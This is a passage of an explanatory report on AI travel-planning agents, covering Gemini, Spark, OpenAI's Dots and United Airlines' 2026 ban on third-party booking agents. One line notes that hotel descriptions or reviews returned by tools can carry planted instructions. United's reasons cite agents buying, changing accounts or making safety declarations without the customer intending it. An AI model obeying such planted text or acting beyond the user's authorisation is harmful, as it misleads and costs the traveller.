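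A trip usually involves several companies, and no single transaction covers them all. If the hotel can be cancelled free of charge, the planner should book it before a non-refundable flight. It can then cancel the room if the flight sells out. Booking the flight first could leave the traveller with a ticket and nowhere to stay. The confirmation screen should explain what will happen if one part of the purchase fails.

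Text returned by tools, such as a hotel description or a review, can also contain instructions that the agent should not follow.

### Gemini and Dots

Google's Gemini can help with a flight up to the point of purchase, but it doesn't make the purchase. Armstrong (2026), in *How Gemini plans such detailed vacation itineraries for you*, says Gemini gets current locations, reviews and prices from Google Maps, Flights and Hotels. If the user turns on Personal Intelligence, Gemini can also draw on Gmail, Photos, Search, YouTube and past chats. It can then find flight and hotel confirmations in the user's email and plan around them, or suggest restaurants based on saved photos of food.

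Gemini Spark, Google's personal agent, works in the background. It can watch Gmail for new bookings and add them to an itinerary in Google Docs. It can also open an airline's website in Chrome, search for flights and start filling in the form, then hand the task back for the user to press "book". According to Armstrong, Spark can also help book accommodation and manage restaurant reservations, and Gemini users can book tours through the Viator app. Armstrong's post is a product announcement without success rates, so it describes the intended features but not how reliably they work.

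OpenAI's agents, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through whatever accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). The data they can reach therefore depends on those accounts. OpenAI launched Dots in September 2026 and on 2 December extended them to subscribers paying $20 a month. CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers* (2026) names Dots and Meta's Muse as agents that people already use to research products, find deals and buy things.

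### United's ban on booking agents

An agent that can buy a ticket may not have the airline's permission to do so. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines announced that it would restrict third-party AI assistants on its website and app, and through travel agencies and aggregators. Vasile (2026), in *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers*, calls this the first such move by a US airline.

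United Airlines' statement *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives two main reasons for the restriction. First, sharing a password with an assistant can expose personal information, and the assistant may buy something, change an account or spend frequent-flyer miles without the customer intending it. Second, automated actions could break federal rules. At check-in, for example, a human has to acknowledge that the bags contain no banned items such as explosives. A planner can remind the traveller to check in, but it shouldn't make that declaration for her.

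United also changed its contract of carriage, the terms that passengers accept when they buy a ticket. *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"* (Schlappig, 2026) quotes the new clause, which prohibits using AI agents to make, change or service a ticket or to buy any product. The definition of an agent covers software that acts even partly on its own, "whether or not Passenger or another individual supervises or approves its actions", so United prohibits an agent's purchase even if the user confirms it.

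The rule is less clear about assistants that only search or fill in forms. The definition includes software that discovers or searches for flights, but the quoted clause prohibits ticketing and buying. Schlappig warns that the broad wording could also affect tools that search for seats available with miles. Gemini Spark leaves the last click to the user, but it has already acted on the airline's site by then, so United could treat it as a banned agent too. The airline's statement refers to "unauthorized" agents, so United could approve some later.

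*United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) also reports that Bank of America had warned customers a week earlier never to share their user IDs and passwords with agents. Raj Ananthanpillai, who runs the identity-verification company Trua, told Smalley that blocking agents "just delays the inevitable" and argued for verified identity tokens. His company could benefit from such a change, but a shared password usually gives an agent the same access as the customer, while a token could let an airline recognise the agent and limit it to certain actions.

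For now, a planner needs to account for what each supplier permits as well as what it sells. If flight A were a United flight, the planner could get its fare from a data provider that has permission to share it, compare it with the alternatives and give the traveller the flight number and date. She would then book the flight herself in United's app. The planner shouldn't mark the flight as booked or commit to a non-refundable hotel until she supplies the confirmation.
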